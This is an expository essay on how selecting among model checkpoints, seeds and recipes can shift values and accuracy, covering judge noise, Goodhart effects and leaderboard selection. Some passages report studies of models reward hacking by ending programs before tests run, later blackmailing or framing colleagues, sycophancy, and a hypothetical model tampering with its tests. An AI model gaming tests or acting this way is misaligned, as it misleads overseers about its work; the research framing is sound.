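Selecting a model for its traits doesn't reveal what produced them, just as picking out an altruistic person doesn't reveal what made them altruistic. A developer doesn't need to know the cause to reproduce the released model, because copying the weights copies its traits exactly, but training a new model with the same traits is harder.

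### How much candidates differ in practice

The idea that near-identical training can produce importantly different models predates chatbots. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They found that such models, some differing only in random seed, could behave very differently on stress tests for specific weaknesses. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

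A developer who runs such stress tests may therefore be able to choose the best candidate without losing any accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues likewise say that requiring the right behaviour need not reduce ordinary test performance.

The random seed used in fine-tuning can also affect a language model's value-related behavior, such as how often it fulfills unsafe requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on ordinary instruction data, repeating each run with five seeds, and tested each model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

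If the scores of the five seeds are normally distributed, a range of 0.09 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. Always choosing the safest of eight seeds would then reduce the share of unsafe requests fulfilled by about 0.06, compared with the average seed. This estimate is probably too high, because 0.09 was the widest gap and some of it was noise, since scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, and selection could undo a small part of that change.

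Changing the data had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning on the same questions caused far less harm when the researchers replaced the human-written answers with ones the Llama model had generated itself.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) report a similar contrast in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on coding problems where it could earn the reward by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. They scored each run for misaligned behaviour in other settings, such as blackmail and framing a colleague. Five runs of this recipe scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four runs of a second recipe, which began with documents presenting such cheating as acceptable, scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

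By the same rough calculation, the spread was about 0.05 for the first recipe and 0.09 for the second. The best of eight runs of the second recipe should score about 0.12 lower than an average run, which might only bring it near the worst runs of the first. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable worked better than either recipe. The model still learned to cheat, but its other scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Selecting among the five ordinary runs could not have achieved this, because all five were more misaligned.

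The side effects of training can differ in size from one seed to another but still go in the same direction. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports training one model to answer in a certain style, using three seeds. The share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. Only the largest increase was clearly different from zero on its own. Testing one checkpoint twice in the same session changed the figure by 0.01 points, so the gap between seeds doesn't look like test-to-test noise. A developer could halve the side effect by choosing the second seed over the first, but couldn't avoid it by choosing among these three.

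*Safety for Whom?* compared two seeds across three recipes and twelve stages of training. The largest difference between seeds was 0.023 in how often the models complied with harmful requests and 0.080 in how often they refused harmless ones on one test. Changing the training data had much larger effects.

Some pools vary far more. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models with known faults to answer more consistently. One version of the method reduced cheating for reward by 27.7 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and cheating increased in roughly a fifth of them. Choosing the best of eight such runs could make a large difference. But these models had deliberately chosen faults, and an ordinary commercial pool may be very different.

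There is also evidence that apparent differences can be mostly noise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied how training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly more generally. Varying the learning schedule produced only small differences in how misaligned the models became. The largest gap between runs shrank as the researchers asked more test questions, as we'd expect if much of it came from small samples. Estimating σ from a short test would therefore have overstated what selection could achieve.

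Larger models may also differ less from seed to seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the predictions of larger models became more alike again, while those of smaller models never did. This is a reason not to apply the spread found in small models directly to large ones, although the study measured text prediction rather than values.

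### Checkpoints and recipes

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how a value-laden trait changes between checkpoints. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. In each test, they gave the model a short moral story and a ready-made verdict, then had the user disagree. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

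In Olmo 3 7B, this measure jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. Choosing between checkpoints from before and after that jump could make a large difference to the measure. The choice would matter much less in other stretches of training. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, the tendency was already present at the first of 53 checkpoints and showed no sustained trend afterwards. Across 29 lineages, the measure typically changed by 0.11, in either direction, from base model to released model.

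Huang and Cai found that most lineages gave way to objections even before post-training, whereas Yao and colleagues found little of this in base models. They may disagree because Yao and colleagues challenged models' own answers to factual questions, while Huang and Cai supplied the first answer themselves and asked about morals. If so, a pool of checkpoints could seem to vary widely on one test of sycophancy and hardly at all on another.

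Models with similar average scores also had different weaknesses. Huang and Cai recorded which of 240 moral stories made each model give way most. Models trained differently from the same base often gave way on different stories. For Tülu 3 70B, the previous training stage identified the released model's weakest stories with a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a related model from the same base. An average sycophancy score therefore combines many partly separate traits, and a developer who selects on it may improve each of them only slightly.

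Selection seems able to shift a model's values more when the candidates were trained with different recipes than when they differ only in their random seeds. Bhatia and colleagues found that different preference-training algorithms produced different values even from the same preference data. The eleven models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on different mixtures of survey answers are an extreme example.

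Doubling the spread of a pool doubles the expected gain, while doubling its size from 8 to 16 raises it by only about a quarter. A developer who wants to select for values should therefore usually train a few quite different recipes rather than many seeds of one. But a wider pool also contains worse candidates, so a judge who picks the wrong one can do more damage.

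## What checkpoint selection achieves in measured comparisons

Developers can keep the last checkpoint by default, so a selection method has to beat that choice to be worth the effort. The experiments that test this measure accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, mostly maths problems, rather than values. Accuracy is much easier to measure than honesty or tact, so these experiments show how well selection works when the correct answers are known.

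### Three rules against the last checkpoint

Chang and colleagues took completed fine-tuning runs of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with up to 14 billion parameters. They applied three rules for choosing a checkpoint from each run, using only validation examples (questions held back from training). They then scored each chosen checkpoint on separate test questions.

The generated-accuracy rule keeps the checkpoint that generates correct answers to the most validation questions. Checkpoint agreement, which needs no answer key, finds the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints and keeps the checkpoint that most often gives the common answer. The validation-loss rule keeps the checkpoint that assigns the highest probability to the reference answers, token by token.

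The table gives the results for 60 runs on maths problems, in percentage points of test accuracy with 95% intervals. The last two columns are for the full validation set of about 310 examples.

| Rule | Gain from raising 32 examples to about 310 | Against validation loss | Against the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
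| Checkpoint agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

More validation examples improved checkpoint selection, but mostly by removing its disadvantage against using the last checkpoint. With 32 examples, the checkpoint with the best generated accuracy was on average 0.31 points worse than the last one (interval for the difference −0.71 to 0.06). With about 310, the two were level on average. Results varied considerably across 19 combinations of model, task and training set-up, with selection by generated accuracy doing better than the last checkpoint in nine and worse in ten.

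The researchers repeated the test on commonsense questions with 12 new runs, using a procedure they fixed before training began. When they selected checkpoints by generated accuracy, using 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 improved the result by 0.87 points. The gain over the last checkpoint was still only 0.09 points (−0.06 to 0.22). Selecting by validation loss gave a result 0.96 points worse than the last checkpoint.

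These intervals don't rule out a benefit from selection. In a further analysis with 1,024 distinct maths questions, selecting by generated accuracy beat taking the last checkpoint by 0.35 points. With only 12 runs, the interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34, so either a gain of a point or a small loss is possible.

The last checkpoint may be hard to beat because the late checkpoints were probably much alike and the last one had seen the most data. The learning rate fell steadily during training, so the final steps changed the weights very little. The study doesn't test this explanation.

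### Choosing by loss or by preference

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Judged by validation loss, the models were overfitting after one epoch, but further training raised people's ratings of the answers. It also raised the scores from a reward model, which the researchers had trained on human rankings to predict which answers people prefer. They chose their final supervised model by its reward-model score because they found that this score predicted human preference better than validation loss did.

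Loss can be a poor guide to answer quality because it depends on the exact wording of one reference answer. An overconfident model's loss rises sharply wherever the reference uses a word the model gave a low probability, even if the model's own answer is just as good.

Of the selection rules described here, this one comes closest to selecting for what people want. The reward model also predicted human preferences fairly well. Reward models trained on some labellers predicted the preferences of others 69.6% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But the labellers were a team of about 40 contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues say their method follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not any broader notion of "human values".

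They used a different rule for models that would go on to reinforcement learning. They gave these models only two epochs of supervised training and chose among learning rates by looking for low validation loss. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) suggests why this can make sense. More epochs of supervised training kept improving a model's score at that stage but reduced what later reinforcement learning could add, and rising validation loss was an early sign of this. The model with the best score after supervised training was usually not the best after reinforcement learning. So a developer choosing a checkpoint midway through post-training may need a different score from one choosing the model to release.

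### Visible and usable variation

On the full set of test questions, the best-looking checkpoint beat the last one by only 0.97 points on average. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was larger, at 3.5 points, but part of that gap probably comes from early checkpoints that nobody would keep, and part of it is luck.

Even that figure is too high, because it was measured on the same questions used to choose the checkpoint. Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used for the choice and by 0.05 points on the other half (interval −0.22 to 0.34). Nearly all of the apparent gain was selection optimism, the amount by which a selected checkpoint's measured score overstates its score on fresh tests. Checkpoint agreement, which doesn't use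 the correct answers, had a smaller apparent gain of 0.28 points, which also vanished on the other half.

The luck comes from which questions happen to be on the test. If a model would answer a fraction p of all possible questions correctly, its score on n randomly drawn questions has a standard error of

√(p(1−p)/n).

For p = 0.5 and 36 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/36), or 8.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of ±16.3 points. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points and the margin of error is ±4.4 points.

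Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions is more precise than using different questions for each, because both are tested on the same mix of easy and hard ones. Only the questions that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between their scores. If these make up a fraction q of the n questions, and the two checkpoints are about equally good, the standard error of the gap is roughly √(q/n).

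This also lets us estimate judge accuracy, r, if we treat a checkpoint's accuracy over all possible questions as its true value. Each checkpoint contributes half of the gap's variance, so r = σ/√(σ² + q/(2n)), where σ is the spread of true accuracy in the pool. The table assumes that q is 10% and σ is one percentage point.

| Questions | 95% margin for one score | 95% margin for the gap between two checkpoints | Judge accuracy, r |
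|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 | ±10.3 | 0.26 |
| 310 | ±5.6 | ±3.5 | 0.62 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.8 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.0 | 0.82 |

The earlier formula for the expected gain, r × σ × m(N), shows how selection can do worse than simply using the last checkpoint. With ten independent candidates, m(N) is 1.54, so the expected gain over an average candidate is 0.4 points for a developer with 36 questions and 1.1 points for one with 500. If the last checkpoint is one point better than average, choosing with 500 questions gains only 0.1 points over it, and choosing with 36 loses 0.6. The runs on maths problems showed a similar pattern, with a small loss at 32 examples and no clear gain at about 310.

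*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how a project learned that small tests can give unreliable scores. The project trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, but only 55.6% and 35.0% when tested on 500 questions per dataset. The 11.1-point drop on TriviaQA is equivalent to four questions on a 36-question test.

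The larger test also reversed the order of neighbouring checkpoints, but the version of the training method that had looked best on the small test was still the best of its family. Verma advises using 36 questions only for a rough impression and at least 500 for choosing a checkpoint. According to the table, even 500 questions can't reliably separate two checkpoints that are a point apart.

Some projects already use validation sets of about that size. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to find the best explanation for a set of facts, tests its supervised checkpoints on 480 validation examples and keeps the one with the most correct answers. Its developers didn't use the final test tasks to choose the checkpoint, so selection optimism can't inflate the published test scores.

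A larger test reduces only sampling error. Verma reports two evaluations of the same version, both with 500 questions per dataset, that gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't resolved the conflict but lists possible causes, including differences in the questions, the description of the search tool and the rules for extracting the answer. A developer who ran half of the candidates through one evaluation and half through the other could pick a worse model, because the two evaluations differ by nearly eight points even on the same version.

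### Choosing among checkpoints from reinforcement learning

Keeping the last checkpoint is a riskier default when training is unstable. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which researchers trained models on maths problems but assigned rewards at random. In one group of 96 runs, 35 reached 50% accuracy at some scheduled evaluation, but only 15 ended at or above that level. Keeping the last checkpoint would have discarded most of those peaks. Random rewards do nothing to preserve an improvement, though, so ordinary runs should lose fewer peaks.

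Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to choose such checkpoints without any extra testing. During training, the model writes eight answers to each question, and the software logs each answer's reward and the probability of its tokens. To score a checkpoint, the method

- collects the questions from the 100 training steps before it,
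- ranks them by uncertainty, which is the average negative log-probability per token of the model's answers,
- keeps only the most uncertain few per cent, and
- averages the rewards on those.

The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that every decent checkpoint gets the easy questions right, so the hard ones show the differences between checkpoints better. But with eight questions per step, the top 3% of a window is only about 24 questions. That is fewer than in the set that misled Verma, although having eight answers to each question reduces some of the noise.

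Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of about one billion parameters or fewer on three maths datasets, with three seeds each and ten checkpoints per run. They compared their selection method with keeping the last checkpoint and with selecting by average training reward, average reward on separate validation questions, or the rewards on the highest-scoring training questions. They tested on four benchmarks, which gave 36 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Their method was best or tied for best in 20 of these, and the last checkpoint was in seven.

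The new method's advantage is smaller than its number of wins suggests. Averaged over the 36 cases in the published results, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.2 points, and nearly all of that came from two benchmarks. The average gain on AMC 2023 was 2.8 points, but the paper describes that benchmark as having 50 problems, so a single problem is worth two points. The gain on MATH-500 was 1.5 points, but the researchers had used MATH-500 to decide what percentage of questions to keep, so part of that gain comes from tuning on the same benchmark. The average gain on the remaining two benchmarks was 0.2 points.

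The method may still be useful, since it takes almost no resources. But in the same results, the standard approach of choosing a checkpoint by its reward on separate validation questions scored about a quarter of a point below the last checkpoint on average. That difference is too small to mean much with three seeds, but it agrees with what Chang and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning.

### What a test on values would need

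None of these studies shows whether selection can improve a model's values. A comparable test would start with completed runs from several training recipes and a fixed pool of checkpoints from each. People would judge each checkpoint's answers for a trait such as admitting mistakes. Researchers would then choose a checkpoint using one set of prompts and score it on another. They would also need to score the last checkpoint and an average one, because almost any selection rule looks good when compared with the worst checkpoint.

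Selection might help more with traits that training doesn't target than it does with maths. Maths training targets accuracy, so the last checkpoint has usually had the most training that improves it. There is no similar reason to favour the last checkpoint on an untargeted trait, which could drift for better or worse. But a trait can also settle early in training, as the stance on immigration did in Bhatia and colleagues' WildChat run, leaving little difference between later checkpoints to select from.

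Measurement would be harder. If one checkpoint misleads users in 5% of its answers and another in 4%, researchers would need about 3,300 answers from each to measure the gap to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This assumes they draw separate prompts for each checkpoint. For the 80 candidates in the earlier example, they would have to judge over 260,000 answers. Using the same prompts for every candidate would reduce the number, but probably not enough for a small team to read them all.

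That calculation also assumes that the judge makes no errors. In *PragReST*, the model judge that grades the validation answers agreed with the human consensus on 80% of 100 reviewed examples. If a judge of honesty misjudged 20% of honest answers and 20% of dishonest ones, the measured rates for the two checkpoints would be 23% and 22.4%. The gap would shrink to 0.6 points and the noise would grow, so each checkpoint would need about 37,000 answers for an equally clear result. If the judge's errors favour one kind of checkpoint, for example because it mistakes a confident tone for honesty, collecting more answers will not correct them.

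Having several people rate each answer would reduce random errors, but not real disagreement about what a good answer is. The people who score the chosen checkpoint should therefore not be the ones whose ratings selected it. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar for their finished models by hiring a second group of labellers who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. But both groups came from the same vendors, so a test on values would need raters who differ more from those whose ratings selected the checkpoint.

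## How selecting on a score produces Goodhart effects

A candidate can top the score table because it is good or because its test happened to go well. A developer who keeps the highest scorer selects for both, and we can work out how much of each they get. Write each candidate's score as

score = true value + error,

and suppose the two parts are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, σ. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ, and the best of eight will on average score 2.01σ above the mean. Judge accuracy, r, is 1/1.41, or 0.71, so by the earlier formula for the expected gain, the winner's true value is only 1.01σ above average. The other half of its apparent gain is error.

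For a judge of accuracy r, error accounts for a fraction 1 − r² of the winner's apparent lead, whatever the size of the pool, but the lead grows with the pool. With 1,024 candidates, the winner would score 4.6σ above average, while its true quality would be only 2.3σ above average. A larger pool therefore produces a better winner, but the winner's score also overstates its quality by more.

The overstatement does no harm if the developer only wants to know which candidate is best, but it matters when they compare the winner's score with something outside the pool. Suppose the current model is 1.5σ better than the average candidate, and the developer knows this precisely from months of use. The best of eight scores 2.01σ and looks like an improvement, but on average it is about 0.5σ worse than the current model.

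When developers select the checkpoint with the highest score, its score tends to regress towards the average on a fresh test. Researchers call this the regressional form of the Goodhart effect.

### The optimizer's curse

Unbiased tests don't prevent the problem. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment. For example, if three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of one point, the highest estimate will on average be 0.85 points too high. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values lie further apart, because the best option then usually gets the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007, but this finding held.

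The standard remedy is to discount high scores before acting on them. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar article, reports that both articles used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method treats the options as members of one population and pulls each estimate towards the population's average, with a stronger pull on less reliable estimates. In the normal model above, this multiplies each candidate's lead over the average by r².

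Discounting doesn't change the candidates' order if they all took the same test, but it can if some took shorter tests. Suppose true accuracy varies across a pool with a standard deviation of two points around an average of 50%. One candidate scores six points above average on 36 questions, and another scores two points above average on 500 different questions. After discounting, the first is expected to be 0.3 points above average and the second 0.9, so the developer should prefer the second.

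### How few bits limit luck

A choice among a few candidates can't fit much noise, for the same reason that it can't convey much about values. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who computes many results from one dataset and reports the most interesting. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, or have tails no heavier than that, the average bias of the reported result satisfies

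bias ≤ σ√(2I).

Here σ describes the errors rather than the true values. The term I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the estimates when the true values are fixed, so it measures how strongly the choice depends on noise.

The mutual information I is at most ln N for a choice among N candidates, so the bias is at most 2.04σ for eight candidates and 2.63σ for 32. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the actual bias is m(N) × σ, which is somewhat lower.

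The limit on luck and the limit on values also share a budget. Let C be the choice, Q the candidates' true quality and E the errors in their scores. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(C;Q) + I(C;E|Q) = I(C;Q,E) ≤ log2 N bits.

The first term is the information the choice carries about true quality, and the second is the information it carries about luck. A choice among 32 candidates carries at most five bits in total. If two of those bits are about luck, at most three are about quality, and the bias is at most 1.67σ.

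The formula sets no practical limit on the bias from training, because a model trained on 10,000 one-bit labels could absorb up to 10,000 bits, which would allow a bias of 118σ.

Bias falls when one candidate is clearly better, because that candidate then wins on nearly any set of questions. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 results, only one of which reflected a real effect. As that effect grew, both the entropy of the choice and the bias fell. Choosing at random among the leaders also lowers the limit on bias, since the choice then depends less on the exact scores. Picking at random from the top four of 32 candidates has the same limit as taking the best of eight. If the data used for the choice are independent of the data behind the reported score, the mutual information I between the choice and the reported scores is zero, and so is the bias.

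### Wrong targets and shared errors

Russo and Zou's bias is the gap between the winner's measured score and the score it would average over many fresh tests of the same kind. If that kind of test measures the wrong thing, fresh tests will measure the wrong thing too.

Suppose a test is long enough to have no sampling error, but its judge gives equal credit for honesty and for a confident tone. If the two traits are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the best of eight checkpoints will score 2.01σ above average on expectation, with about half of that coming from each trait. Selection favors a confident tone by the same arithmetic as it favors luck. A score raised by luck would tend to fall on a retest, but this one would stay the same, and the formula correctly puts the bias at zero.

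Errors that affect all the candidates equally can distort a release decision without changing which candidate ranks first. If a faulty answer key gives every candidate four extra points, their ranking stays the same. Yang and Chen (2026) include this effect in their model of test scores in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, where question difficulty affects every model equally and cancels in any comparison. But the extra points don't cancel when the developer compares a score with a fixed standard. A candidate that deserves 77 points would pass a release threshold of 80, and comparing it with the other candidates wouldn't reveal the error.

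The Goodhart effect also has forms that don't come from random error. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds over the usual range stops holding outside it. Longer answers may be better up to a few paragraphs, so a judge who rewards length could choose well from an ordinary pool of models and badly from one that contains a rambling model. In the causal form, somebody changes the proxy without changing the quality it was meant to indicate. Careful models may cite more sources, but training a careless model to add citations doesn't make it careful. In the adversarial form, somebody who knows the measure deliberately exploits it.

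Selection alone mostly avoids causal Goodhart effects. If careful models in an existing pool cite more sources, picking the model with the most citations will tend to find a careful one, because selection doesn't change the link between carefulness and citations. Developers lose this protection once they train new candidates to cite more sources.

### When errors have heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, more selection always helps, though by less and less. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that more selection can fail to help when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

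Whether a very high score indicates a good candidate depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose a score is the sum of value and error, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a candidate scores 10. The probability density of a value of 5 with an error of 5 is proportional to e^(−25), and that of a value of 0 with an error of 10 to e^(−50). The first combination is vastly more likely, so a very high score usually indicates a good candidate with some luck. If huge errors are much more common than a normal distribution implies, a huge score most likely comes from one huge error, and the candidate is probably ordinary.

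Kwa and colleagues prove two results about what happens as the required score rises without limit, assuming that error and value are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected value of the candidates that reach that score approaches the average for all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit.

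In a hypothetical pool of checkpoints, one in 1,000, good or bad, happens to trigger a bug in the grading software that adds between 20σ and 2,000σ to its score. The grader is otherwise perfect.

| Candidates | Chance that the bug picks the winner | Expected gain in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 1.4σ |
| 32 | 3% | 2.0σ |
| 128 | 12% | 2.3σ |
| 1,024 | 64% | 1.2σ |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0σ |

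A bigger pool helps up to a point, but beyond that it mainly gives the developer more chances to find the bug. The judge would have looked excellent in a trial on 32 candidates, since 97% of such pools don't contain the bug.

A score with an upper limit, such as a percentage of correct answers, can be wrong by only a limited amount, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result. But for a finite pool, a limit of 100 may be too loose to help much. If the candidates' true accuracy varies by only one point, a bug that adds 20 points will decide the choice whenever it occurs.

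Some evidence suggests that the errors of real judges are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The rewards mostly looked roughly normal, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards and found only modest rewards. Heavy-tailed errors would normally show up in the rewards, so these results make light-tailed errors likely, but the test covered only two fairly small models.

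Independence is a more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it doesn't seem to hold in practice. If errors are independent of value, selection can't do worse on average than a random pick. But suppose the grading bug helps only models that tamper with their tests. The bug then favours the least honest candidates, and the winner may be worse than average even if the error is small and bounded.

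### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. Its scores work like chess ratings, so a 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published the score of only one. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

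The Leaderboard Illusion describes a test of how much luck could contribute to a model's score on Chatbot Arena. Researchers submitted the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points.

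LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, and two copies with that much noise would typically differ by about 12. But a company that always published the higher of two such scores would still gain about six points on average without improving its model.

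LMArena also objected that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It calculated that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but they use the approximation √(2 ln N), which overestimates the expected maximum. The exact expected maximum gives 14.3 points under their assumptions, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds.

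Most of the larger gain comes from real differences between variants. In one of the appendix's examples, the variants' true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting adds an error of 6.3 points. The best of 50 variants would score about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points come from Arena voters liking it more, and only about four come from luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias. LMArena replies that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes LMArena as calling tests that help models fit millions of people's preferences "a positive thing".

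LMArena has the better case if votes measure what people value. If votes also reward something else, such as flattery, the 43 points include some of that, and collecting more votes will not remove it. The practice is also unfair to a competitor who submits only one version, because the leaderboard then compares the best of 50 versions with a single unselected one. Singh and colleagues simulated a weaker family of models overtaking a stronger one in this way. Such a ranking may be accurate about the released models but misleading about which company trains better ones.

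In an earlier reply, LMArena said that it published only the score of the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison answered that this missed the most interesting point, because a company could still release whichever version scored best and keep the other scores private.

New votes are free of the luck that helped a model get chosen, because they are independent of the choice. LMArena (2025) now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after release. How well this works depends on whether the old votes stay in the average. If 3,000 old votes overstate a score by 14 points and remain in the average, adding 2,000 new ones still leaves the score about eight points too high.

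Benchmarks with fixed questions don't receive new votes. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much the top score on such a benchmark is overstated. They repeatedly draw a smaller random set of its tasks, find the winner on that set, and measure how far the winner's score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the result to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders each scored 79.2% in the snapshot they used, with an estimated overstatement of 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

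Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Their correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. A developer could use the same method on an internal score table. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't remove the luck, which comes from having a limited number of them.

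Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so luck inflates the best score less than it would if the variants were independent. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants, the number Meta tested, need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are.

How strongly the random errors in models' scores are correlated depends on how the leaderboard combines its tests. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. Question by question, the variants' results correlated at 0.90. When the two tests were weighted equally, the random errors in the variants' average scores correlated at only 0.46, because GSM8K contributed 91% of the random variation and the variants' results were less correlated on it. If the subjects covered by MMLU are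 also treated as a random sample, the correlation rises to 0.92. When a developer averages benchmarks equally, the smallest one may therefore determine which of several closely scored models is selected.

Small score gaps can weaken a ranking more than hidden selection does. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent entries on another leaderboard and found that 391 of the gaps were too small to be statistically convincing, even if nobody had tested extra variants.

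### Using the same test again and again

So far, the pool has been fixed before anyone sees a score. In practice, developers often look at the results, change the recipe, train new candidates and run the same test again. The N in Russo and Zou's limit must then include every candidate that could have won under some other set of scores, even those nobody trained.

Suppose a developer tests 80 candidates in ten rounds of eight, choosing the best each time and building the next eight from it. If all 80 had existed from the start, the bias would be at most 2.96σ. But ten successive choices allow 8^10 possible paths, which can carry up to 30 bits of information, so the limit rises to 6.4σ. The bias in real projects should be well below this limit, since later candidates also win on merit.

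Developers who see exact scores can learn even more about the test. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it carries up to nine bits. A hundred such scores could in principle carry more than the 500 bits in an answer key of yes-or-no questions. Developers can gradually fit a training recipe to one set of questions without seeing the key, just by keeping whatever raises the score.

One remedy is to release less information. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning contests, reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A contestant who submits many slight variations then learns almost nothing from the failures and can't combine the variations that did well by luck into a better result.

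Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in the same year. The developer works with one set of questions, and a program keeps a second set hidden. When a candidate scores about the same on both, the program reports only the score on the first set, which the developer could have computed anyway. When the scores differ by more than a tolerance, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. The method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data.

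The noise makes the developer's next choice depend less on the test's errors. Russo and Zou's I measures this dependence. In one of their simulations, adding randomness to the choice reduced bias considerably, but it also reduced the number of real effects found when these were of moderate size.

The simplest remedy is to keep two separate tests, one for development and one that nobody uses until the choice is final. This makes the choice somewhat less accurate. In the earlier example, where true accuracy varied by one point, judge accuracy was 0.82 with 1,000 questions and 0.71 with 500. Reserving half of the questions would therefore reduce the expected gain by about 13%, but it would provide an unbiased score. The second test stays unbiased only while its results do not affect training or selection. If a team sees a poor final score, goes back to training and returns with another candidate,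 it has started to select on the reserved questions.

Reusing evaluation data often seems to do less damage than the theory allows. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against one set of data, while a separate set, used once, decided the final ranking.

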